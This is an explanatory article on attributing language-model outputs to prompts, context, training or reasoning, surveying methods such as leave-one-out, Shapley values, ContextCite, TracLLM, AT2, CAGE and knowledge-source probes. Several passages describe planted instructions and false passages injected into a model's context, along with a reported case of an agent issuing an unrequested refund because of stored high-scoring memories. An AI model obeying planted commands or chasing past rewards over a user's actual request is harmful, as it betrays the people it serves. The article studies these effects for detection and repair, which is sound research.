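# Attributing an AI system's outputs to its prompt or to its own reasoning

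## What would it mean for an output to come from the prompt or from the model?

Output attribution means finding out what caused an AI system to give a particular answer or take a particular action. These systems are mostly large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word from the text before it. A model may give an answer because its instructions suggested it, because a document it was reading contained it, because it learned the answer in training, or because it worked the answer out. The finished text can look the same in every case. To tell these cases apart, researchers change the inputs and run the model again, take measurements inside the model, test its stated reasons, and keep logs of what it did.

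Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave many copies of one AI system the same international survey and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They told every copy to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. The prompts differed only in one short paragraph, which gave half of the copies the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration and the other half the outlook of a researcher in favour. The first group tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, while the second tended to find that it raises support. Part of this gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which analyses gave more support to a hypothesis when the assigned outlook more strongly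 favoured confirming it.

Did those conclusions come from the paragraph or from the model's own analysis? Each report rested on statistics that the model had actually computed, after making choices nobody had dictated. Answering the question requires defining some terms.

The *prompt* is the text that a developer or user gives the model before it answers. It includes any system prompt, which contains standing directions that the developer usually writes and the user often cannot see. An *instruction* is any part of the prompt that tells the model what to do, how to behave or what to expect, so the paragraph about immigration is an instruction even though it contains no command. The *context* is everything the model can read when it produces its next word, including the prompt, documents and the model's own earlier text. The *weights* are the numbers set in training, and they store the knowledge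 and tendencies that the model has before it reads a prompt. Many models also produce *written reasoning*, or a chain of thought, before the answer. An *agent* is a model that acts in repeated steps through *tools*, such as a code interpreter or a browser, with the result of each step added to the context.

### Five possible origins

Suppose an agent has a folder of survey data and ends its report with the sentence "Immigration lowers support for the welfare state." If the user wrote that this was the expected result, the sentence could come from that instruction. It could also come from other text in the context, such as a published article in the folder whose conclusion the agent repeated without being told to believe it. Or it could come from the weights, since the model was trained on plenty of writing about immigration and welfare and could have produced the sentence even if the folder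 were empty.

The agent's sentence may come from the data, meaning that different survey answers would have led to a different sentence. The agent may also have inferred something during the task that none of these sources contains. For example, it might notice that one country's respondents seem to have misread a question, drop that country, and only then get a negative estimate.

An output seldom comes from the prompt alone or the model alone. For example, an agent's inference about a misread question depends on the data, on statistical habits in its weights, and perhaps on an instruction that made it look harder for problems in one direction than in the other. Once the agent writes the inference down, it becomes part of the context and influences what follows. Because a prompt can influence an answer through the model's reasoning, showing that the reasoning produced the answer does not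 rule out the prompt as a cause.

### Text in the context that nobody meant as an instruction

Most of what an agent reads during a long task is not instructions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in an engineering post that an agent running in a loop keeps generating data that could matter for its next step. By the hundredth step, the original request may be a small part of the context, and the rest may be tables, error messages and the agent's own notes.

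Developers have rules for how a model should treat this material. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) labels each message as system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Instructions from the first three carry authority, in that order. The model should ignore commands in tool results, quoted text and its own earlier messages unless a higher instruction delegates authority to them. OpenAI's more recent explainer, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, keeps this chain of command central. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* has a similar rule for documents, search results and tool outputs. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but not simply carry them out.

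Such rules determine which text a model *should* obey, but text with no authority can still influence its output. A table of survey results should heavily influence an agent's conclusions, for example, and an agent sometimes follows a command planted on a web page, though it shouldn't. *ASIDE* (2025) explains part of the reason: an ordinary language model converts instructions and data into numbers in the same way, so nothing at that first stage marks which words are there to be followed. *ASIDE* proposes a change of architecture that adds such a mark. Separating instructions from data had no precise meaning for language models until recently, when *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) offered a formal definition and a way to measure it.

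Role labels can also mislead an investigator, because a developer may send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, as the *Model Spec* notes. The model then continues from those messages.

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that issues a refund when a customer asks for news of a delayed shipment. The cause was a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores, rather than the customer's request or the agent's instructions. Someone who looked for the cause only in the customer's message would not find it, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had thought of the refund unprompted.

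### Causing an output and supporting it

The usual test of a cause is counterfactual: would the output have been different if this one thing had been different? With a language model it is possible to find out, because one can edit the input and run the model again. Models choose their words partly at random, however, so a single rerun proves little. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats each step of an agent's run as something to intervene on, repeats the rest of the run many times, and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. In symbols, the effect of having input $x$ instead of $x'$ on an outcome $y$ is

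$$P(y \mid do(x)) - P(y \mid do(x')),$$

where $do(x)$ means that the experimenter sets the input to $x$ and lets everything after it unfold.

The formula leaves open which comparison to make and what to hold fixed. Deleting the sentence "we expect a positive effect" is a different experiment from replacing it with "we expect a negative effect", and the two can give different answers about the same sentence. *The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) shows why the second choice matters so much for language models, whose earlier words are both their output and their later input. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we want to know which words explain "noir". If every earlier word may receive credit, much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt may receive credit, the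 answer is "black".

An agent's notes raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the prompt led the agent to write "the negative estimate is probably an artefact". If an experimenter deletes the prompt but keeps that note, the conclusion may stay the same because the prompt has already influenced the note. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating attribution to a model's own earlier words as evidence of how the prompt shaped the whole response. To test whether a prompt steered an analysis, it is usually better to change the prompt and have the agent start again.

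The word "attribution" can refer to either causing an output or supporting it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. *Corroborative attribution* identifies a source that backs up an output because it contains the same words, a paraphrase, or something from which the output follows. *Contributive attribution* identifies a source that helped cause the output. In the paper's running example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer regardless of which model gave it and whether that model ever processed the page. Whether the page is contributive depends on what the model would have answered without it. Under one of the paper's proposed tests, a source is contributive if removing it changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometers",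 but not if removing it changes the answer to "3,475,000 meters", which means the same thing as the original answer.

The main definition takes "without it" to mean training the model again with the source left out. An appendix extends the idea to text in the context, and this wider sense is the useful one for prompts. Leaving text out of the context and seeing what the model produces also takes far less compute than retraining.

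The evidence in a data analysis can support its conclusion well without showing how the agent reached it. A regression table in an agent's report may support the conclusion, but a reader can't tell from that whether the table led the agent to the conclusion or whether the agent went through forty tables until one agreed with what the user expected.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a research team runs an agent many times on one dataset and counts how often it reports a positive effect. The team varies the prompt, which is either neutral or leading (it mentions that the user expects a positive effect). The team also varies the data, which are either real or shuffled to remove any true relationship. The figures in this example are made up.

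| Share of runs reporting a positive effect | Neutral prompt | Leading prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 60% | 90% |
| Shuffled data | 10% | 45% |

With real data, the leading prompt adds 30 percentage points (90 − 60), and with shuffled data it adds 35 (45 − 10). Using real instead of shuffled data adds 50 points under the neutral prompt (60 − 10) and 45 under the leading one (90 − 45). The interaction is the difference between the prompt's two effects, 30 − 35 = −5, so the leading prompt adds slightly less when the data already favour a positive report. The minus sign means little, because it depends on how the prompt's effect is measured. As a share of the points left to gain, the effect is larger with real data (30 of 40) than with shuffled data (35 of 90).

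The share of the rise in positive reports that is "due to the prompt" depends on which change is made first, and neither order is the correct one. The rate rises by 80 points from the bottom-left cell to the top-right. If one switches to real data first and then to the leading prompt, the prompt accounts for 30 of those points, or 37.5%. In the opposite order, it accounts for 35, or about 44%. Neither change accounts for the original 10%, and a different "neutral" prompt would alter all the figures.

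The two answers are close here because the interaction is small, and with no interaction they would agree. But if the agent reported a positive effect only when it had both the real data and the leading prompt, the prompt would account for everything or nothing, depending on the order. Shah describes this case for two steps of an agent's run that cause a failure only together. Each step looks fully responsible while the other stays in place, so the two effects add up to about twice the failure they are meant to explain. One reasonable convention for dividing credit is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over the possible orders. It gives each of Shah's steps half, and in the table above it would give the prompt 32.5 of the 80 points, about 41%.

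The table also does not explain any single report. If the leading prompt never turns a positive report into a negative one, a third of the positive reports in the top-right cell (30 of every 90) would not have been positive under a neutral prompt, but the table does not show which ones.

### When the model already knew

Counterfactual tests miss causes when a result is *overdetermined*, meaning that two causes are each enough to produce it, so removing either one changes nothing. This happens whenever a prompt states a fact that the model already holds in its weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage of documentation stating that a command, `df.append()`, works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables. A model that learned this in training will answer correctly with or without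 the passage. A method that scores text by the effect of removing it will therefore give the passage a score near zero, the same as an irrelevant passage.

Trinh and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a passage can contribute to an answer. The text of the pandas passage made no difference to the answer because the model had a second copy of the knowledge in it, but that knowledge was essential. They also distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A passage is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model can succeed with little else. The pandas passage may well be sufficient without being necessary, so a removal test alone would understate its contribution.

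A strong effect in the data can hide a leading prompt. Suppose the effect is so strong that the agent reports it in 98% of runs, whatever the prompt says the user expects. The prompt then looks harmless, and only runs on weaker or shuffled data would show that it could have produced the finding without support from the data.

### Trust, repair and responsibility

The origin of a finding matters most directly because it affects how strong the finding is as evidence. In the invented table, the shuffled data can represent a world with no relationship. Under the neutral prompt, a positive report is six times as likely with the real relationship as without it (60 against 10). Under the leading prompt, it is only twice as likely (90 against 45). A reader who began at even odds should therefore be about 86% confident in the relationship after a positive report from the neutral prompt and 67% after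 one from the leading prompt, even if the two reports are word for word the same.

The right fix also depends on where an output came from. Rewording the customer's request will not fix an agent that issues refunds because of a stored memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, describe the Air Canada chatbot that told a traveller about a bereavement-fare rule that did not exist. Correcting the documents in the context would fix such an error if it came from a faulty document, but not if the document was right and the model answered from its weights instead.

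In that case the airline was liable for what its chatbot had said. Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties write the context. A user who asks a neutral question may get a slanted answer because of a system prompt that only the developer has seen. People also assign blame differently depending on how independent the system appears. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user whose instruction led a language model to direct a second, agentic tool to break into bank accounts. When the AI had little agency in the story, participants judged the human to be the main cause and the most to blame. When it had a moderate amount, they ranked the agentic tool first, ahead of both the language model directing it and the user.

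## Which parts of the prompt changed the output?

To repair the agent that issued a refund because of a stored memory, someone first has to find that memory among everything else the agent had read. Context attribution methods search for such passages by dividing the context into pieces, usually sentences, and scoring each piece by how much it contributed to a particular response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defined and named this task, building on older methods for explaining what classifiers do. The scores are contributive, meaning that they measure how much a piece caused the response, not whether it supports what the response says. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, a search for supporting text may find nothing, but the misread sentence should score highly.

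### Leaving out one sentence

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one sentence and measures how much less probable the original response becomes. The model does not write a new response. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a researcher can feed it a finished response and compute how probable that response was. In the version used by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, the score of sentence $s_i$ is

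$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}),$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question and $C$ the context. If the response has a probability of 0.8 with the sentence and 0.1 without it, the score is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. A score of zero means that the deletion made no difference, and a negative score means that the sentence had made the response less likely.

Keeping the response fixed avoids the randomness that makes a single rerun uninformative, but it makes the score depend on exact wording. An instruction to use British spelling could score highly for a long report without affecting its finding. ContextCite can limit the score to one statement by computing only that statement's probability given the response before it.

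Leave-one-out needs one forward pass (one run of the model over the text) for the full context and another for every sentence, so 500 sentences take 501 passes. AttriBoT reduces the computation in three ways. It reuses the computation for the text before each deletion, which saves about half the arithmetic. It deletes whole paragraphs first and then examines only the sentences in paragraphs that mattered. It can also substitute a smaller model from the same family. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. Together these methods made the process more than 300 times faster. Agreement on factual questions doesn't guarantee that a small model would respond as a large one does to a hint about what the user expects. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026)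 studies theoretically how many calls to a model are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once, with a guarantee, if the model's behaviour is stable in a defined sense.

### Two passages that do the same work

Leave-one-out fails when more than one part of the prompt is enough to produce the response. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage in its context is a planted command to output April 22, 2025, and another is an ordinary statement that the season launches on that date. Deleting either passage leaves the other to support the same answer, so both score close to zero.

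The Shapley value, the rule for dividing credit by averaging over orders, avoids this by testing each passage in every possible combination with the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ passages, and $v(S)$ is the probability of the response when the context contains only the passages in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the passages in $S$ come before passage $i$. For the *Andor* question, suppose the answer has probability 1 if the context contains either passage or both, and 0 if it contains neither. There are two orderings. If the command comes first, it raises the probability from 0 to 1, and if it comes second, it adds nothing. The same is true of the news item, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

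Now take another example from Wang and colleagues, in which the context says that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both sentences to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. In idealised form, the two cases look like this:

| Score of each passage | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Passage used alone | 1 | 0 |
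| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value finds the relevant passages in both cases but doesn't distinguish between the cases. Determining whether deleting the planted command would have prevented the answer still requires the leave-one-out score.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because 20 passages already have more than a million subsets. Researchers usually estimate them from a random sample of orderings. TracLLM reduces the computation further by scoring large groups of passages, discarding the groups that contribute least, splitting the rest in half and repeating. It also averages only a passage's largest contributions across orderings, for example the top 20%, so that a passage that matters only in combination with certain others keeps a high score. In the example about heights, each sentence would then score close to 1. However, the scores no longer add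 up to the total effect, so they lose one of the main advantages of Shapley values.

Other methods save time by replacing $v$ with something easier to compute. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbour predictor, which guesses a response token by finding tokens in the context that follow similar text. It can then compute exact Shapley values for single tokens such as names and dates. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a language model split an answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point, then calculates Shapley values from those ratings. Both methods could help a reader check facts, but neither deletes anything from the original model's context. MaxShapley's credit is corroborative, although it uses the same formula as causal methods.

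### Random deletions and a linear fit

ContextCite estimates every sentence's score together, from a modest number of random deletions:

1. Divide the context into $d$ sentences and keep the original response $R$ fixed.
2. Draw a random mask $v$, a list of $d$ zeros and ones in which each sentence has an even chance of a one.
3. Delete the sentences marked zero and compute $f(v)$, the probability of $R$ given what remains.
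4. Convert that probability to $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which suits a linear model better because it has no upper or lower limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $n$ masks, then find the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(g(v_j) - b - w \cdot v_j\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

The weights are the scores. The last term, a lasso penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the model can be fitted with fewer masks than sentences. One example needed only 32 masks for 98 sentences. This works because few sentences usually matter. For 95% of the statements that Llama-3-8B produced in a news summarisation task, at most 11 sentences changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more when deleted individually. In a question-answering task, the figure was six.

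Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced two tests that have become standard. The top-$k$ log-probability drop deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences together and measures the fall in the log-probability of the response. A larger fall means that the method found more important sentences. The linear datamodeling score, which comes from earlier work on training data, checks the scores as predictions. It draws new random masks, adds up the scores of the sentences that each mask keeps, and computes the rank correlation between those sums and the actual probabilities:

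$$\text{LDS} = \rho\bigl(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{w \cdot v_1, \dots, w \cdot v_m\}\bigr).$$

With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity, across two small models and three datasets. When an instruction planted in the context took over the response, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

Under both metrics, a score is good if it predicts the effects of deletion, so neither can show whether deletion was the right thing to measure. Planting a cause gives a partly independent check, because the experimenter knows where it is. Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction at five places in long documents. In a second experiment, they added five false passages to the database from which a model retrieved 50 texts. For one dataset from each experiment, the table gives each method's precision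 (the share of flagged passages that were planted) and average time per case.

| Method | Planted instructions | Seconds | False passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 9 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Sampled Shapley | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |

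Leave-one-out did badly because removing one planted passage left four others supporting the same wrong answer. The repetition may also have hurt ContextCite, since one copy's effect is visible only when a mask drops the other four, which occurs once in 16 masks. The most surprising result is in the bottom row. Giving the model one passage at a time was as precise as TracLLM on the planted instructions and took about a hundredth of the time. This worked because each planted passage could produce the wrong answer on its own, but it would fail on the sentences about Alice, Bob and Charlie. Investigators seldom know in advance which kind of case they have, so they have good reason to run more than one method.

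Later work has mostly tried to get better attributions from fewer model calls. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use earlier results to choose each new mask. With 40 calls per response on HotpotQA, deleting the sentence their method ranked highest lowered the response's log-probability by 0.52, compared with 0.43 for ContextCite. They acknowledge that older methods may do better when many calls are available. Their method needs token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not reveal. For such models, TracLLM can compare the text of the responses instead.

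### Gradients and attention as cheaper signals

A gradient measures how quickly the probability of a response would change if one slightly altered the numbers that represent a token inside the model. Computing it takes a single backward pass, however many sentences the prompt contains. But the gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the actual input. If a passage already has its full effect, altering it slightly may not change the probability, even though removing the passage would change it a lot.

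Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the model's score for the response. Suppose that $F$ climbs from 0 to 0.9 over the first half of the path and then stays flat. The ordinary gradient at the end is zero, while the integrated gradient is 0.9. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so every score is relative to the baseline.

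A black picture is a common baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the end-of-text marker and approximate the integral in 20 steps. A different baseline could change how the same sentences rank. Nguyen points out that a straight path between two tokens' numerical representations passes through points that correspond to no real token, and that proposed alternative paths also change the scores.

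Using attention takes even less extra compute, because the model calculates it anyway. A transformer, the design behind most language models, contains hundreds of components called attention heads, each of which gives weights to earlier tokens as the model produces the next one. Averaging those weights worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. The heads do different jobs, and the weights from many of them are a poor guide to which text mattered.

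AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of passage $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on the passage, averaged over the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. The researchers took 2,000 examples, made 32 random deletions in each, and chose the coefficients that best predicted the effects. This costs about 64,000 forward passes, but only once for each model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

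AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new linear model for each response to the results of many deletions, even on a Phi model where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from general instruction-following examples also worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Still, an AT2 score is only a prediction of what deletion would show, based on how the attention heads usually behave. When one passage is very important to an investigation, it makes sense to use AT2 to find candidates and then delete them to check.

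### Joint effects and the choice of question

Some parts of a prompt affect the output mainly in combination. In *JoPA*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) consider a prompt that asks for a story about a doctor and his patient. Deleting "doctor" changes little, because "patient" suggests a doctor, and deleting "patient" changes little for the same reason. A method that removes one word at a time may therefore rank "his" as the most important word.

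JoPA, which Chang and colleagues first released in 2024 as *XPrompt*, instead looks for the group of $k$ tokens whose joint removal makes the original response least probable. A prompt of 50 tokens has more than two million groups of five, so JoPA can't try them all. The search begins by removing the $k$ tokens with the largest gradients. It then repeatedly tries swapping one removed token for one that remains, and keeps the swap if the response becomes less probable. The researcher has to choose $k$, and the search returns only one group even if a different group would have nearly the same effect.

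"Removal" itself can mean several things. ContextCite deletes the words, AT2's training blocks the model's attention to them, and some of the methods that Walker and Ewetz tested replace them with other text. The choice matters most for short words. Deleting "not" from "we do not expect a positive effect" leaves a prompt with the opposite meaning. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over every token that could have stood in that position, weighted by how probable the model considers each one given the rest of the prompt. Their score is

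$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{-\mu})},$$

where $r$ is the response, $p$ the prompt and $p_{-\mu}$ the prompt with the token at position $\mu$ left unspecified. The score for "not" then measures what that word added compared with the words that might have replaced it.

Nguyen argues that an attribution score means little until the researcher states five things: which output to explain, which parts of the text may receive credit, how the model generates text, what stays fixed, and which of the model's numbers the method divides. Changing which words may receive credit can change the answer, as in the translation of "The dog is black".

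Nguyen thinks many apparent disagreements between methods come from such unstated differences. These differences explain only some of the disagreements, because in the experiments with planted passages every method had the same target and precision still ranged from 0.06 to 0.94.

### Influence that passes through the model's own text

Long responses are harder to attribute because what the model has already written influences what it writes next. If a method scores only an agent's conclusion and holds its earlier notes fixed, it captures the prompt's direct influence but misses any influence that passed through the notes. ContextCite does this when it attributes a single statement. Many other methods have a similar gap because they add up the prompt's direct influence on each sentence they want to explain and discard the influence of earlier generated sentences.

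Walker and Ewetz propose a remedy called CAGE. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depended on every earlier piece of text, including earlier generated sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. These scores form a graph with arrows from earlier text to later text, and CAGE follows every path back to the prompt.

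Take a conclusion with three pieces of text before it: an instruction, a data summary and the agent's note. The numbers are invented.

| Influence on | Instruction | Data summary | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.9 | 0.1 | none |
| Conclusion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Looking only at direct influence, the data summary seems three times as important to the conclusion as the instruction (0.3 against 0.1). But the note accounts for 0.6 of the conclusion, and the instruction accounts for 0.9 of the note. The path through the note therefore adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the instruction, for a total of 0.64. For the data summary it adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, for a total of 0.36. The ranking reverses. If the matrix $A$ holds all the direct influences, CAGE does this calculation for every piece of text at once:

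$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

The first term contains the direct influences, the second contains the paths with one intermediate step, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct-influence scores on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main paper, with average improvements of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a third, which contained maths problems. CAGE also did better in 17 of 20 comparisons that measured whether the scores covered all the sentences needed to solve a maths problem.

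The rescaling is a significant limitation when separating the prompt's influence from the model's. Because the influences on each sentence must add up to 1, CAGE divides the whole conclusion among the texts in the context and leaves no share for the weights. It would trace a conclusion entirely to the prompt even if the agent would have reached the same conclusion from an empty folder. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any sentence that made the conclusion less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend both choices as necessary for stable results, and they found that relaxing them made the scores considerably worse.

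Several methods extend the idea. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths in models that handle images as well as text. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through the turns of an agent's conversation and can use ContextCite or another method for each turn. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) builds a causal model of the steps in one piece of written reasoning, using a number of forward passes proportional to the number of steps. Separate tests are needed to show whether such reasoning produces the answer.

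None of these methods can show what an agent would have written under a different prompt, which still takes new runs.

### An effect is not obedience

A high score means that a passage affected the probability of a response, not that the model followed the passage as an instruction. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a planted command to transfer money, and reports that it found the command and ignored it. That report would be extremely improbable without the command, so the command would score very highly even though the agent did not obey it.

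A statement about what the user expects is harder to interpret. It could make a positive conclusion more likely because the model favors answers the user wants, because it treats the expectation as evidence about the data, or because the statement put the word "positive" into the context. All three would raise the score, so a high score doesn't show which one occurred. A low score doesn't show that a passage had no influence either, since deleting the passage may not change the output if the model already has the same information from another source.

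In the *Andor* example, the command and the news item have the same Shapley value, although only the command is an instruction. A researcher could find out which one the model follows by changing the date only in the command and checking which date the model outputs.

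## Did the answer come from the prompt or from training?

Deletion tests can miss a passage whose content the model already learned in training, as with the pandas documentation, because deleting text from the context does not remove that learning. To measure how much this distorts attribution, an experimenter has to control what the model has learned, but outsiders rarely know exactly what text a developer trained it on.

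### Teaching a model the material first

Trinh and colleagues got this control through fine-tuning, continuing a model's training on chosen text. They fine-tuned models on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared each model before and after. With no documents in the prompt, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models had learned a good deal.

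Their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 questions, each with a context built from six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents that the researchers held back. GPT-4o selected the most relevant passages and smoothed them into one text, with markers showing each passage's origin. The researchers then ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on the two 8-billion-parameter models and on Qwen3 32B.

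They first checked whether each method ranked the passages in the same order before and after fine-tuning. Their measure was rank-biased overlap,

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is the share of passages that the top $d$ of both rankings have in common. With $\rho = 0.5$, half of the score depends on whether the same passage comes first. Identical rankings score 1, and the actual scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. By the same formula, two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the least consistent methods did barely better than chance.

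Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. That is true of the knowledge in the passage, but a score for the passage's text should fall once the model can answer without reading it. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the probability of the response, shifted downwards after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores, which come from the model's internal representations, changed only slightly. Random sampling and other side effects of fine-tuning may also have changed the ranking of some passages.

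The researchers then tried to use the scores to label each passage as "context" or "weights". None of the four methods produces such labels, so they added rules. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as a context source if it received at least an average share of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared two quantities:

$$s_i^{\text{context}} = \frac{s_i^+}{\max_j s_j^+}, \qquad s_i^{\text{weights}} = p_\emptyset\,\bigl(1 - s_i^{\text{context}}\bigr).$$

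Here $s_i^+$ is the passage's score with negative values set to zero, and $p_\emptyset$ measures how well the model can produce the response without context. The passage is labeled "context" if the first quantity is at least as large as the second. If the model can fully recover the response without context ($p_\emptyset = 1$), a passage needs at least half of the top score to get this label.

Guessing would label half of the passages correctly. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. On both 8-billion-parameter models, the scores separated the two kinds of passage no better than chance at any cutoff.

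This is good evidence that removal scores can't reveal whether a model has already learned a passage. It is weaker evidence of which source the model used, because the correct label records whether the passage was in the fine-tuning data, and a model can still read a passage it has seen before. The test also included only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context. The model needed neither the familiar nor the unfamiliar passages, so there was little reason for their removal scores to differ. Because the highest score is never below average, the rules label at least one passage "context" whenever any score is positive, even if the answer came entirely from the weights.

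### Reading the source from the model's internals

Brink and colleagues avoided deletion scores and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. The probe needed training examples whose source was clear. Their pipeline, AttriWiki, creates these by leaving the model only one source at a time:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and select up to three of the names in it.
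2. Test whether the model can produce each name without seeing it, using a dialogue, a direct question and the passage cut off just before the name. One success is enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knows the name, delete every mention of it from the passage. If not, keep the name and delete a different one, so that both kinds of passage have undergone similar editing.
4. Add an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and record the model's activations as it completes the sentence.

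If a model knows Mary Shelley, her name is removed from the passage so that the model has to recall it; otherwise the name stays in and the model has to read it there. About 20,000 Wikipedia pages yielded between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The main probe combines the activations $h_\ell$ from all $L$ layers of the model and estimates the probability that the answer came from memory:

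$$\bar h = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p(\text{memory}) = \sigma(w^\top \bar h + b).$$

Training sets $w$, $b$ and the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, which are positive and add up to 1. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the probe's performance on the two classes and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Wording alone could explain only part of this result. Passages about famous things use different vocabulary from passages about obscure ones, but classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67.

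Without retraining, the probe was also 92% to over 99% accurate on two other sets of questions. However, a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have been right every time, because SQuAD always supplied a passage containing the answer and WebQuestions never supplied one. Brink and colleagues therefore added irrelevant passages to questions that the model could already answer. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

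The probe did worse on a decoy test, in which the researchers again used an unrelated passage, but one that happened to contain the correct answer. Its accuracy fell to 0.72, and the accuracy of a more complex, nonlinear version fell to 0.54, close to guessing. The linear probe evidently responds in part to the answer's presence in the text. Some of these apparent errors may be correct, though, because having the answer in the passage could have helped the model produce it.

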